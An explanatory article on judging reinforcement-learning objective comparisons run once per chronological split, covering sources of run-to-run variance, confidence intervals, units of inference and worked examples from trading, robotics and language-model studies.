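# Judging reinforcement-learning comparisons run once per chronological split: variance, confidence intervals and the number of runs needed

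## What is being compared, and where the noise comes from

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers who apply it to data that arrive in time order, such as prices or news, often want to know which of two ways of calculating the reward produces the better model. A common experiment trains one model with each reward on an earlier stretch of data, scores both on a later stretch, repeats this over a few stretches and reports the average difference in score. Training takes a lot of computing time, so many researchers train each model only once per stretch. The average difference then reflects both the effect of the reward and several sources of random variation.

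### Changing only the objective

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent chooses each action using its policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the agent has observed to an action, and the environment then provides a new observation. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. For a trading agent, the observation might be the last twenty days of prices, the action a set of portfolio weights, and the reward the day's return after costs.

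Patterson, Neumann and colleagues stress in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent generates part of its own training data, unlike a program that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. This is true even when the agent trains on recorded prices, which its actions can't change, because the actions it tries, and therefore the rewards it sees, differ from one training run to the next.

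The learning objective is the reward or loss that training optimises. To change only the objective, a researcher keeps the network, the data, the amount of training and the final scoring rule the same. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *AllocFlow* with a model that trades cryptocurrency futures. They trained the same starting model separately with each of four rewards, including cumulative return and the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility), and scored every result on the same later period, November 2024 to December 2025. A run is one complete training of one model, from starting weights to final score. An arm of the comparison is one objective and all the runs trained on it.

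Which reward wins can depend on the metric. In *AllocFlow*, the cumulative-return reward gave a higher annual return than the Sharpe reward (60.6% against 51.4%) but a lower Calmar ratio (3.61 against 4.04), which is annual return divided by the worst fall from a peak. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in language models trained to forecast news events. A reward for correct answers alone gave better accuracy than a reward based on the Brier score, which also measures how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes. But the model trained for accuracy alone had a worse Brier score than a forecaster that always gives its answer a probability of zero. Training on the sum of the two rewards gave the best accuracy and matched the Brier reward on the Brier score.

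Changing the objective can change the noise as well as the result. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes a trading agent whose reward is its own return minus the market's return. The agent cannot influence the subtracted term, so this reward and the plain return have the same best policies. Yet for an agent that holds the asset with no trading costs, the plain return moves with the market every day while the relative reward stays at zero. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, say that the benchmark term in their stock-trading objective changes the variance of the learning signal but not its expected direction. There is therefore no reason to assume that two arms have the same spread between runs.

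### Why the splits follow the calendar

Researchers usually shuffle data that has no particular order and test on a random part of it. This is risky for time series because neighbouring observations resemble each other, and a shuffled split lets a model train on Tuesday and Thursday and then be tested on Wednesday. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) compared how accurately shuffled and time-ordered methods estimated a model's later error. Shuffled methods worked well on artificial stationary series, whose statistical properties stay constant over time, but on 62 real series the methods that kept the time order gave the most accurate estimates.

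A chronological split is a training period followed by a later test period. One split gives a result for one stretch of history, so researchers move the boundary forward and repeat, a practice known as walk-forward testing. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) defines its two main forms. Both start with a window of *w* observations and advance by *s*. An expanding window keeps everything, so the second training set runs from 0 to *w* + *s*. A sliding or rolling window drops the oldest data, so the second training set runs from *s* to *w* + *s*. With yearly steps and a four-year start, the first three splits look like this:

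| Split | Expanding window trains on | Rolling window trains on | Both test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | years 1–4 | years 1–4 | year 5 |
| 2 | years 1–5 | years 2–5 | year 6 |
| 3 | years 1–6 | years 3–6 | year 7 |

The expanding window uses all the earlier data, but its later models train on more history than its earlier ones, and this difference alone may explain a trend across splits. The forecasting study *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026) avoids the problem by using a fixed-length window for each test year from 2018 to 2025, with seven years for training, one for validation (choosing when to stop training) and one for testing. It also runs each of seven network designs ten times per split, for a total of 560 runs, compared with 56 at one run per split. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) applies both kinds of window to the same five test blocks and leaves a gap before each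 block. The gap matters when a training example's outcome falls some days after its date, because without it the last training examples would contain outcomes from the test period.

*Yield Curve Forecasting* warns that a method may suit the particular order in which events happened. Rearranging the windows or adding more splits does not remove this risk, because every split comes from the same historical record.

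### Five splits, ten runs

The following data are fictitious. A researcher trains one model with objective A and one with objective B on each of five chronological splits. Higher scores are better.

| Split | Objective B | Objective A | Paired difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 45 | +4 |
| 2 | 55 | 57 | +2 |
| 3 | 38 | 37 | −1 |
| 4 | 62 | 68 | +6 |
| 5 | 47 | 51 | +4 |
| Mean | 48.6 | 51.6 | +3.0 |

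The paired difference is A's score minus B's score on the same split, which removes whatever the two arms share. Both objectives did well on split 4 and badly on split 3, so B's scores span 24 points and A's span 31, while the differences span only 7. Objective A wins four splits out of five, by 3.0 points on average. The question is whether A is better, or whether ten new runs or five other periods could just as easily have put B ahead.

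### Where one score gets its noise

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable. On this view, the recipe that scored 45 in the first row might have scored 42 or 49 on another attempt.

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A neural network starts from random weights, and the training program usually shuffles the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, the policy also samples its actions so that the agent tries new ones and can discover what works. If an action happens to earn a reward early in training, the update makes that action more likely, which changes the later training data. These draws come from random number generators, and the seed is the number that starts them, so changing the seed gives a new run of the same training procedure.

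To find out how much each source of noise contributes, an experimenter can vary one and hold the rest fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) does this for image generators, varying the starting weights, the data order and the random noise that their training method injects at each step. Varying the injected noise alone reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation between runs, the weights alone 67% and the data order alone 51%. These shares add up to more than 100%, and so do their squares, which are the shares of variance. In language-model training, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that new starting weights alone, or a new data order alone, gave nearly as much spread as both together. Apparently any small disturbance is enough to change the course of training, so fixing one source reduces the spread less than one might hope. Neither study involved reinforcement learning, where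 the sampling of actions adds another source of noise.

Hardware adds randomness that the seed does not control. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In standard double precision, working from left to right, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and may add them in a different order on each run. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists this among the things a seed does not fix, along with the timing of parallel worker processes, which can change the order in which data reach the model.

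Lin and colleagues found that repeated trainings from one seed covered 70% of the range of test returns they saw across a hundred seeds, even though two of their trainings with the same seed began from network weights identical to the last bit. They suggest a mechanism but did not measure it. Their agent holds only the fifteen stocks to which it gives the largest weights, so a difference in the last digits can swap one stock for another. The changed action then changes the data for the next update, and the difference can grow over 1,200 training episodes.

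Seed variance is the variance of the score when only the randomness of training changes. On hardware like this it includes the effect of rounding, which also changes from run to run. Seed variance can easily be larger than the effect under study. *Why2Speak* (2026) has three runs for each of two rewards, and the scores differed more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. A single run of each could have put either reward ahead.

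Evaluation noise is the variation in one trained model's score when a researcher scores it again, or scores it on other data from the same period. The variation from rescoring on the same data can be zero. In *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, the model always gives its most probable output, and one trained model got 278 of 510 correct in each of three scorings on different processors. Training with new seeds still changed the result.

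The second part remains, because a test period holds a limited number of days or questions. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a simple formula describes this part well when the metric is accuracy. If a model has a true accuracy *p* and answers *n* independent questions, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Chandak and colleagues compared their rewards on 207 questions. With that many questions and a true accuracy of, for example, 30%, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points, and correlated errors would make the actual figure larger. Investment returns can vary far more. In one experiment by Lin and colleagues, pairs of models shared an average of 13.7 of their 15 holdings, but the returns within a pair differed by as much as 311 percentage points.

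The last source of noise is the period itself. Lin and colleagues also tested a rule of holding the fifteen stocks that had risen most over the past sixty trading days. The rule trailed buying and holding every stock by 11 points in 2022, then beat it by 52 in 2023, by 24 in 2024 and by 68 between January 2025 and July 2026. The rule involves no training and no random numbers, so seeds cannot explain those swings. The gap between two learning objectives can also change from period to period if, for example, one suits rising markets and the other suits falling ones. Split-by-objective variance is the variance, across periods, of the true advantage of one objective over the other. Pairing removes the difficulty that both arms share in a period, but not this variance.

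The −1 in split 3 could have several causes. Objective A may have had an unlucky training run or B a lucky one, the particular test days may have suited B, or A may really be worse in periods of that kind. With one run per arm in each split, the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

### The statistical terms

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by one less than the number of scores. More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation, but they do not make it smaller.

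The standard error measures how far the mean would move if someone repeated the whole experiment. For *n* independent scores it equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so it shrinks as *n* grows. Lin and colleagues measured the daily correlation between their model's ranking of stocks and the ranking by actual returns. Chance alone moves one day's figure by about 0.10, so over 345 days the standard error is 0.10/√345, or 0.0054. Their measured average was 0.0043, less than one standard error from zero. This calculation assumes that the days are independent, and most mistakes with error bars begin with such an assumption. The unit of inference is the thing whose independent repetitions justify the error bar, and *n* has to count those units, which may be test items, runs or periods.

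A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range of estimates for the true mean. In the common version that Patterson and colleagues set out, the interval is the mean of the scores plus or minus *t* standard errors. The multiplier *t* is larger when there are fewer scores, because the standard deviation is then estimated less precisely. For 95% confidence, *t* is 4.30 with three runs, 2.26 with ten and 1.96 with a thousand. If many researchers repeated the experiment and each computed a 95% interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true mean, provided that the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve.

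A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two arms did not truly differ. It is not the probability that the arms are equal, and a large p-value may only mean that the study was small. Power is the probability that a study detects a true difference of a given size. Lin and colleagues compared their standard training settings with a version that had a threefold higher learning rate (the size of each update). The p-value on the validation data was 0.55 with five runs on each side, which were too few to show the difference, and 0.0008 with a hundred.

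## Deciding what the claim is about before computing anything

In the invented table, objective A leads objective B by an average of 3.0 points over five splits. A researcher could use that number to support four different claims, from the narrowest, a description of the trained models in the experiment, to the broadest, a forecast. Each claim has its own unit of inference, so an error bar that suits one can be far too narrow for another.

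| Claim | Unit of inference | What must be repeated | What one run per split can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| These two trained models differ on this test data | Test item | Scoring, on more items of the same kind | A full answer for each pair of models, if the test has enough items |
| The two objectives differ on these periods | Run | Training, with new seeds on the same splits | An estimate of the average gap, but no separate measure of training luck |
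| The two objectives differ on periods like these | Period | The whole comparison, on other periods | An estimate and a rough interval, if the periods are a fair sample |
| The two objectives will differ in future | Period, including those still to come | Nothing, until the future periods have happened | A forecast that holds only if the future resembles the test periods |

### Two trained models on one test set

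On split 4, the model trained with objective A scored 68 and the model trained with B scored 62. If the scoring involves no randomness, the six-point lead on those exact test items needs no error bar. The researcher does need one to claim that A's model would also do better on other items of the same kind, such as other questions about the same months. The unit of inference is then the test item, so the researcher takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item and computes the standard error of the average difference.

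In *Decoupling Perception from Description*, Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained CGTime, a fairly small language model, to answer questions about the statistical properties of time series. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it was to the computed value. On a fixed set of 2,000 questions, CGTime averaged 0.288, and the best of ten other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, averaged 0.244. The 95% interval for the paired difference ran from 0.022 to 0.065, which is good evidence that this copy of CGTime answers such questions better than GPT-5.4-nano. Feng and colleagues also ask whether their training recipe produces the ability. The interval can't be used to settle that, because it doesn't include the variation that would come from training CGTime again.

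One run per split is enough for claims about particular models. The invented experiment could support five such claims, one for each pair of models. This requires the test items to be close to independent, but neighbouring days in the same market often are not.

### Two objectives on the same periods

The claim "objective A beats objective B" is usually about the training procedures rather than the ten models they produced. For the five periods in the table, it means that A would have the higher average if the researcher trained with each objective many times on every split. The unit of inference is the run, so the researcher needs several seeds per objective on the same splits.

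With one run per arm, the average gap of 3.0 is not biased towards either objective, but the table does not directly show how much it would change with new seeds. The spread of the five differences cannot show this either, because it combines random variation between training runs with real differences between the periods.

*Why2Speak* shows how misleading a single run can be. A language model follows a group conversation and writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to speak or stay silent. The experimenters wanted to know whether the decision depends on that reasoning, so they trained the model with two rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct decision. The faithfulness reward is also 1 for a correct decision, but rises to 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision.

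After training, the experimenters either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler text of the same length, and counted how often each change altered the decision. In the model before this training, cutting the reasoning altered 27.7% of decisions and filler altered 40.3%. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that half of the real reasoning preserved the decision more often than filler did, so the content of the reasoning matters.

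Each reward had three seeds:

| Reward | Seed | Dependence gap | p-value from the item-level test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | +0.046 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy | 2 | −0.070 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy | 3 | +0.110 | 0.00000025 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | +0.080 | 0.00012 |
| Faithfulness | 2 | +0.110 | 0.0000087 |
| Faithfulness | 3 | +0.063 | 0.0013 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the items where one kind of tampering changed the decision and the other did not. If both kinds were equally disruptive, those items would split like fair coin tosses, so a very uneven split gives a small p-value.

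All six runs pass the usual 0.05 threshold, yet the accuracy reward produced gaps of opposite sign. Half of the real reasoning preserved the decision better than filler with seed 3, but worse than filler with seed 2. These results don't contradict each other, because each test gives strong evidence about one trained model, and the models differ.

If the experimenters had stopped after seed 1, they would have reported 0.080 for faithfulness and 0.046 for accuracy. Across the nine possible pairings of one run from each arm, the faithfulness reward comes out ahead in six, the accuracy reward in two, and one is a tie. The gap ranges from 0.180 in favour of faithfulness to 0.047 in favour of accuracy.

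### Why thousands of test items cannot replace a second run

Suppose that the experimenters had trained once with each reward but had an unlimited supply of test conversations.

Each training run produces one set of weights, which is used for every test item. If chance in training made the model rely more on its reasoning, that affects its answers throughout the test. Averaging over items removes differences between items, such as a few unusually easy conversations, but it doesn't remove this effect of training. As the number of items grows, the average therefore approaches the value for that one model, not the average across models trained with the same reward.

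Likewise, the difference between two models converges to the effect of the reward plus the difference in their luck. With one run on each side, no calculation can separate the two.

The p-values in *Why2Speak* imply that the choice of test items gives each gap a standard error of roughly 0.02. The standard deviation of accuracy across the three runs is 0.091. Using a hundred times as many items would cut the 0.02 to 0.002 but leave the 0.091 almost unchanged.

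More items can make the error worse. Seeds 2 and 3 of the accuracy reward differ by 0.180, about six times the item-level standard error of such a difference. An item-level test would therefore find a significant difference between two runs of the same reward, and adding items would make it more significant.

With runs as the units, the average gap is 0.029 for accuracy and 0.084 for faithfulness. The difference is 0.056 with a standard error of 0.054, about as large as chance alone would typically produce. *Why2Speak* likewise concludes that the two rewards are indistinguishable and that the run is the right unit of inference.

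Its summary that results varied more between runs than between rewards depends on the accuracy arm, though. The three faithfulness runs span only 0.047, hardly more than the choice of test items alone would produce. Perhaps the faithfulness reward makes training more consistent, but three runs per arm are too few to establish that.

A single run can still prove that something is possible. In another experiment, *Why2Speak* trained one model with a reward that deducts half a point for staying silent when it should have spoken. The model missed 15.8% of those moments, compared with 57.9% before training, and still wrote out its reasoning every time. However, it also spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The paper presents this as an existence claim about one run. The run shows that a reasoning model can reach such a low rate of missed moments, but not how often training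 with this reward would achieve it.

### Resampling runs instead of what they produce

The same mistake is possible in trading research. *GoAnt* (Zhao and Sha, 2026) describes a program that searches for formulas that predict share returns. Each search of price and volume data finds, on average, 34 good formulas that differ enough to count as separate formulas. Treating the formulas from one search as 34 observations would repeat the mistake.

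Zhao and Sha instead run every method with five seeds and use a bootstrap over the seeds. The bootstrap repeatedly draws five results at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and computes their mean. The range that holds the middle 95% of these means is the confidence interval. They never resample the formulas within a run. The search builds new formulas out of earlier ones, so one lucky find can influence many later results. Resampling the formulas would narrow the interval without making the result more reproducible.

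They also do not pair runs that share a seed. Two methods that start from seed 101 receive the same stream of random numbers, but once their first decisions differ, the same numbers are used for different choices. In the invented table, the pairing comes from the shared test period and would remain even if the two arms used different seeds.

Five seeds per method still leave a lot of uncertainty. Zhao and Sha compare methods with a test that uses only the ranking of the ten runs. There are 252 equally likely ways to assign the ranks, so even when every run of one method beats every run of the other, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, the smallest possible. Zhao and Sha rightly call less clear comparisons inconclusive rather than evidence that the methods are equal.

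The limit is stricter than they say. They correct for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, which for ten baselines requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/10, or 0.005, and even a perfect separation would not meet that threshold. The paper also omits the intervals and the results for individual seeds, so readers cannot check the run-to-run noise behind its headline average improvements of 57% and 97% over the strongest baseline.

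### When the trained model is what matters

There is a good case against always insisting on repeated runs. Suppose an investment firm has the two models from split 5 and plans to deploy one without retraining either. If A's model leads because of a lucky seed, the firm still benefits, because it will use the weights that seed produced. The firm would spend money on a second run with another seed and learn nothing about the models it already has.

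Here item-level uncertainty is the right kind, and thousands of test items help to reduce it. The interval from Feng and colleagues is therefore useful to someone choosing between CGTime and GPT-5.4-nano. If two models cost the same to use, the firm does not need a significant difference, because it has to pick one and the higher scorer is more likely to be better. The interval then helps it judge whether more testing would be worthwhile.

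This argument has two limits. First, if the firm retrains its model every month, luck affects each training run differently, so the firm is choosing an objective. Second, a test on one period, however many items it has, shows little about how the chosen model will do when conditions change.

### Other periods of the same kind

Zhao and Sha repeated their searches with five seeds, then tested the resulting formulas, unchanged, on a single later window. With price and volume data, the formulas from their program kept 64% of their original quality, against 61% for a version that stores its formulas in a fixed grid. Five seeds can help to show whether that gap of three percentage points would recur in new runs, but one window is not enough to tell whether it would recur in a different test period.

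The invented experiment has the opposite design, with five periods and one run per arm in each. If the claim is about periods like these, the unit of inference is the period and *n* is five. Each paired difference comes from a new period and new training runs, so the spread between the differences reflects both sources of variation. One run per split therefore suits the broader claim about periods in general better than a claim about these five periods. More seeds on the same splits would make each difference more precise, but *n* would still be five.

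The calculation treats the five periods as independent draws from a larger collection, but consecutive years are not a random sample of history, and overlapping training windows make the splits less independent.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight language models trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price, in a simulation of the 2025 market. One task covered 102 separate trading days. Each model went through each case once, and the confidence intervals come from resampling the cases. *LiveOption* says that these intervals "primarily reflect variation across market episodes", not the variation from rerunning a model on the same cases.

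That second kind of variation exists because the models choose their words partly at random, so another attempt at the same day could lead to different trades. The intervals already include some of it, since each model made new random choices on each of the 102 days, but nobody can tell how much from one attempt per day. The same is true of training luck when there is one run per split. In the trading study, however, the intervals don't include luck from the language models' original training, because the same weights made the decisions every day.

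Luo and colleagues are even more cautious about a task that covers only five assets. They call its results descriptive patterns rather than estimates for a wider population.

### The assumption about future periods

A claim about the future also requires an assumption that statistics cannot supply, namely that coming periods will have the same mix of regimes as the test periods. A regime is a stretch of time with its own typical behaviour, such as a long rise in prices or a financial crisis.

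Suppose A's true advantage is +6 points in rising markets and −6 in falling ones, and prices rose in all five test periods. The paired differences would then cluster around +6, and adding seeds or more rising-market periods would narrow the confidence interval around that value. If prices fall in half of the coming periods, A's average advantage will be zero. The test data could not have shown this because they included no falling markets, and a confidence interval doesn't account for kinds of period that were never sampled.

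A real comparison in the options study depends on the market in this way. Luo and colleagues compared the language models with a fixed rule of regularly selling call options on shares already held. The seller of a call collects a fee and gives up any gain above a set price. In 2025 the models beat the rule by an average of 17.6 percentage points.

All five assets rose in 2025, and the models did better mainly because they sold fewer calls. On AMD and Google, where holding the shares gained 65% and 54%, the rule ended about 47 points behind holding. On Tesla, which gained the least at 15%, the rule beat the models by 10.7 points. In a flat or falling market, the rule would have kept its fees and given up little, so the overall ranking could easily have reversed. Resampling the days of 2025 will not reveal this, because every resample contains only days from that year. The paper warns against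 extending its results to other market regimes without further tests.

Several good periods in a row are less reassuring than they seem. If Lin and colleagues had used only data from 2023 onwards, they would have seen their rule of holding recent winners beat buying and holding every time, and missed its failure in 2022. Even if the mix of regimes stays the same, a method that is better on average can still lose in the next period, as split 3 of the invented table may illustrate.

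A researcher can check the assumption by fixing both objectives now and testing them on a future period. Until then, it helps to say what kinds of market the test periods contained and explain why A's advantage should carry over to other kinds.

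## How much results change when the same training is repeated

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a test with a 0.05 threshold should flag about six of them by chance. The example therefore shows that identical training can produce a convincing false difference, but not how often. Experiments from 2026 give a better idea of the size of the problem, which varies enormously.

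### One hundred runs of one trading agent

Lin and colleagues trained 100 models from scratch under the same protocol. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Every day, each model chose 15 of 103 Taiwanese stocks and paid a charge on its trades. The test period ran from January 2025 to July 2026.

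Buying all the stocks on the first day and holding them returned 240%. The median model returned 190%, and 29 of the 100 models beat buy-and-hold, including two that returned 1,128% and 2,222%. A researcher who trained only once, with the same code and data, would have had a 29% chance of getting a model that beat buy-and-hold. With three runs, the chance of getting at least one such model is 1 − 0.71³, or 64%.

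Much of this spread probably comes from holding so few stocks. Lin and colleagues also simulated 200 portfolios of 15 randomly chosen stocks, with about as much trading as the models did. These portfolios covered the same range of returns, with a median of 189%. Before trading costs, a model picked at random beat a random portfolio 52% of the time, with a 95% interval from 44% to 60%. Each training run seems to end with a somewhat different set of stocks, and in a market that more than tripled, owning one or two of the biggest winners can greatly raise the return. The same chance variation would affect a comparison of any two objectives on this test.

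### Why the same seed can give a different model

Lin and colleagues also trained five times with one seed on one device. Test returns ranged from 83.1 percentage points below a passive benchmark to 306.7 points above it. They report that this spread of about 390 points is 70% of the range across all 100 models, which would make the full range about 557 points. That figure must exclude the two best models, because the best one beat the benchmark by almost 2,000 points. With both included, the share falls below 20%, but the same seed still produced models well above and well below the benchmark.

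The seed fixed the starting weights but not the order of arithmetic on the graphics processor, so the suspected cause is a rounding difference that swaps one stock for another and then grows during training. A researcher could test this by recording the first day two repeats hold different stocks and how quickly they diverge afterwards.

Training a network to copy a known rule can also give different results from run to run. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate a rule of buying recent winners. Two runs with the same seed on the same device returned 183% and 281%, the first below the buy-and-hold return and the second above it.

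Software can force arithmetic to run in a fixed order, which makes each seed repeatable but slows training. Results still differ between seeds. An experiment in *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) separates variation between repeats of one seed from variation between seeds. Many robot-training systems run the simulator and the learning program separately, and messages between them can be delayed by varying amounts. Haridevan, Kang and Shan put both into one process, so that every action takes effect at the next step of the simulated physics. They then used PPO to train a drone to hover, with five runs from one seed and five from different seeds.

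The five runs with the same seed had identical weights at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) and the same final score, 18.43. The runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. The five identical scores therefore count as only one draw from the distribution of scores across seeds, and they don't show what another seed would give. Fixing the seed is still useful for finding bugs and for letting others check a result.

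### Two smaller trading studies

AlphaGen uses PPO to search for formulas that predict share returns. In *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, Li, Liu and Liu (2026) compared it with Agora, their own system of cooperating language models. They tested both on Chinese shares over 91 trading days in 2026 and scored each system by its Sharpe ratio.

Li and colleagues annualize this ratio of average return to standard deviation. If a portfolio gains 0.05% on an average day and its daily standard deviation is 0.5%, the daily ratio is 0.1. Over 252 trading days, the average return grows by a factor of 252 but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √252, so the annual ratio is 0.1 × √252, or about 1.6. A negative ratio means the portfolio lost money on average.

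AlphaGen's ratio was +1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another, on the same days and with the same settings. The average over three seeds was −0.76, so the third was near −0.54, and the standard deviation was 2.2.

Agora scored +1.87 in its only full run, which took about 60 GPU hours and 4,500 calls to language models. Li and colleagues argue that its lead of 2.6 over AlphaGen's three-seed average is stronger evidence than its lead of 0.54 over AlphaGen's best seed. But if Agora's results vary as much as AlphaGen's, which have a standard deviation of 2.2, the standard error of the 2.6 lead is 2.2 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 2.5, nearly as large as the lead itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured Agora's variation and call a second run their most important missing experiment.

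The short test period explains part of the variation in AlphaGen's scores across seeds. Based on the daily returns alone, the 95% interval for its best seed runs from −1.97 to +4.37, which implies a standard error of about 1.6. Two equally good portfolios with different holdings could easily differ by two points over 91 days. The differences in score may therefore overstate the differences in quality between the three seeds' formulas.

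In *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, Djomo Goimba (2026) trained an agent with five different seeds on a single chronological split. The agent divided its money among five large American technology companies. It was trained on data from January 2018 to July 2024 and tested on the period from then to March 2026.

| Seed | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
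|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10.1% | 0.34 | 29.4% |
| 123 | 74.3% | 1.29 | 31.0% |
| 456 | 132.6% | 1.78 | 29.0% |
| 789 | 35.5% | 0.69 | 32.5% |
| 999 | −11.4% | −0.16 | 28.6% |

The agent's average return over five runs was 48.2%, against 33.6% for a portfolio with equal amounts of each stock. Djomo Goimba gives a standard deviation of 51 percentage points, which matches dividing the sum of squared deviations by five. Dividing by four, the usual choice for a sample, gives 57 points and a standard error of about 25 points for the average. The run with seed 456 alone would have suggested a huge advantage, but the five runs together vary too much to show that the agent beats equal weighting.

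By a standard index, the agent's portfolios were on average about as concentrated as one divided evenly between fewer than two stocks. Yet the largest fall from a peak varied little between seeds, from 28.6% to 32.5%. A study can therefore be much too small to compare returns but large enough to compare another property of the same models.

### Spread outside trading

Robot experiments have fewer extreme results, but the effects they study are often small too. *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a mathematical constraint when training a robot's vision network helped the robot complete tasks. The robot learned by copying demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The study used 13 seeds for each version and gave every trained robot 50 attempts at each of ten tasks.

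The constraint raised the success rate by an average of 4.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.6 across the 13 paired differences. It helped with 10 of the 13 seeds, so about a quarter of single-seed comparisons would have missed or reversed the improvement.

Wen and colleagues then worked out what a three-seed study could have reported. There are 286 ways to choose three seeds from 13, and the average effect in those subsets ranged from −2.6 to +10.1 points. Most subsets would come closer to four points. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about one subset in twenty would have the wrong sign, but a researcher with only three seeds cannot tell whether those seeds form a misleading subset.

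Language models also vary between training runs, even when they start from the same pretrained weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on worked examples to reason in Greek, again without reinforcement learning. One configuration, run with three seeds, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions.

The weak run's decline was uneven. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two runs, and omitted the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure rather than steady random variation, but three runs are too few to tell. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, so the seed changed the accuracy score without affecting the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

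Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error from the choice of questions, which they give as ±3.4 points. The exact ratio depends on the measure used. The standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling questions is about 1.7 points, so the ratio of standard deviations is about 2.5 and the ratio of variances is more than six. All these ratios are very uncertain because there were only three runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the true standard deviation between runs could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

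### Experiments in which the runs agreed

In some reinforcement-learning comparisons, the result has clearly held when training was repeated. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards for training a language model to improve machine-learning programs. One depended only on whether the final program succeeded. The other added a score for each action, based on how much more likely the action became when a copy of the model could see a summary of a working solution.

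Across three seeds per reward, success rates were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% with the simpler reward and 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% with the richer one. The average gap of 20.8 points is about 25 times the standard deviation between runs, so comparing any single run of each would have correctly shown that the richer reward did better.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, found a smaller but still clear difference. They compared their method, CAMG-RL, which teaches a language model to keep notes in files during long tasks, with CompactionRL, which teaches a model to summarise its earlier work. Both used the same task rewards, so the comparison concerns the form of memory, not the objective. With five runs each, CAMG-RL averaged 55.3% with a standard deviation of 2.9, and CompactionRL averaged 47.1% with a standard deviation of 3.5. The 8.2-point gap is about four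 standard errors.

If the scores are normally distributed, comparing a single run of each method would still have put CompactionRL ahead about once in 28 times. The same study also allows a fair comparison between training noise and sampling noise. Resampling the test tasks for one CAMG-RL model gives a 95% interval from 51.6% to 57.2%, or a standard error of about 1.4 points. The standard deviation between training runs is twice that, and an interval based only on the tasks does not include this variation.

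The next table compares each gap with the spread between runs. Where the two arms have different standard deviations, the last column uses the square root of their average variance.

| Comparison | Runs | Standard deviation between runs | Gap | Gap divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora against AlphaGen's best seed (Li and colleagues) | 3 for AlphaGen, 1 for Agora | 2.2 for AlphaGen | 0.54 | 0.2 |
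| PPO against equal weighting (Djomo Goimba) | 5 | 57 points | 14.6 points | 0.3 |
| Robot vision with and without a constraint (Wen and colleagues) | 13 per arm | 2.7 and 3.8 points | 4.0 points | 1.2 |
| Notes in files against summaries (Luo and colleagues) | 5 per arm | 2.9 and 3.5 points | 8.2 points | 2.6 |
| Richer against simpler reward (Yu and colleagues) | 3 per arm | 0.6 and 1.0 points | 20.8 points | 25 |

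The size of the effect explains much of the contrast. CAMG-RL's spread is close to the robots', but its gap is twice as large. Three seeds would not have been enough in *MLToolBench* either if the two rewards had differed by one point instead of 20.8.

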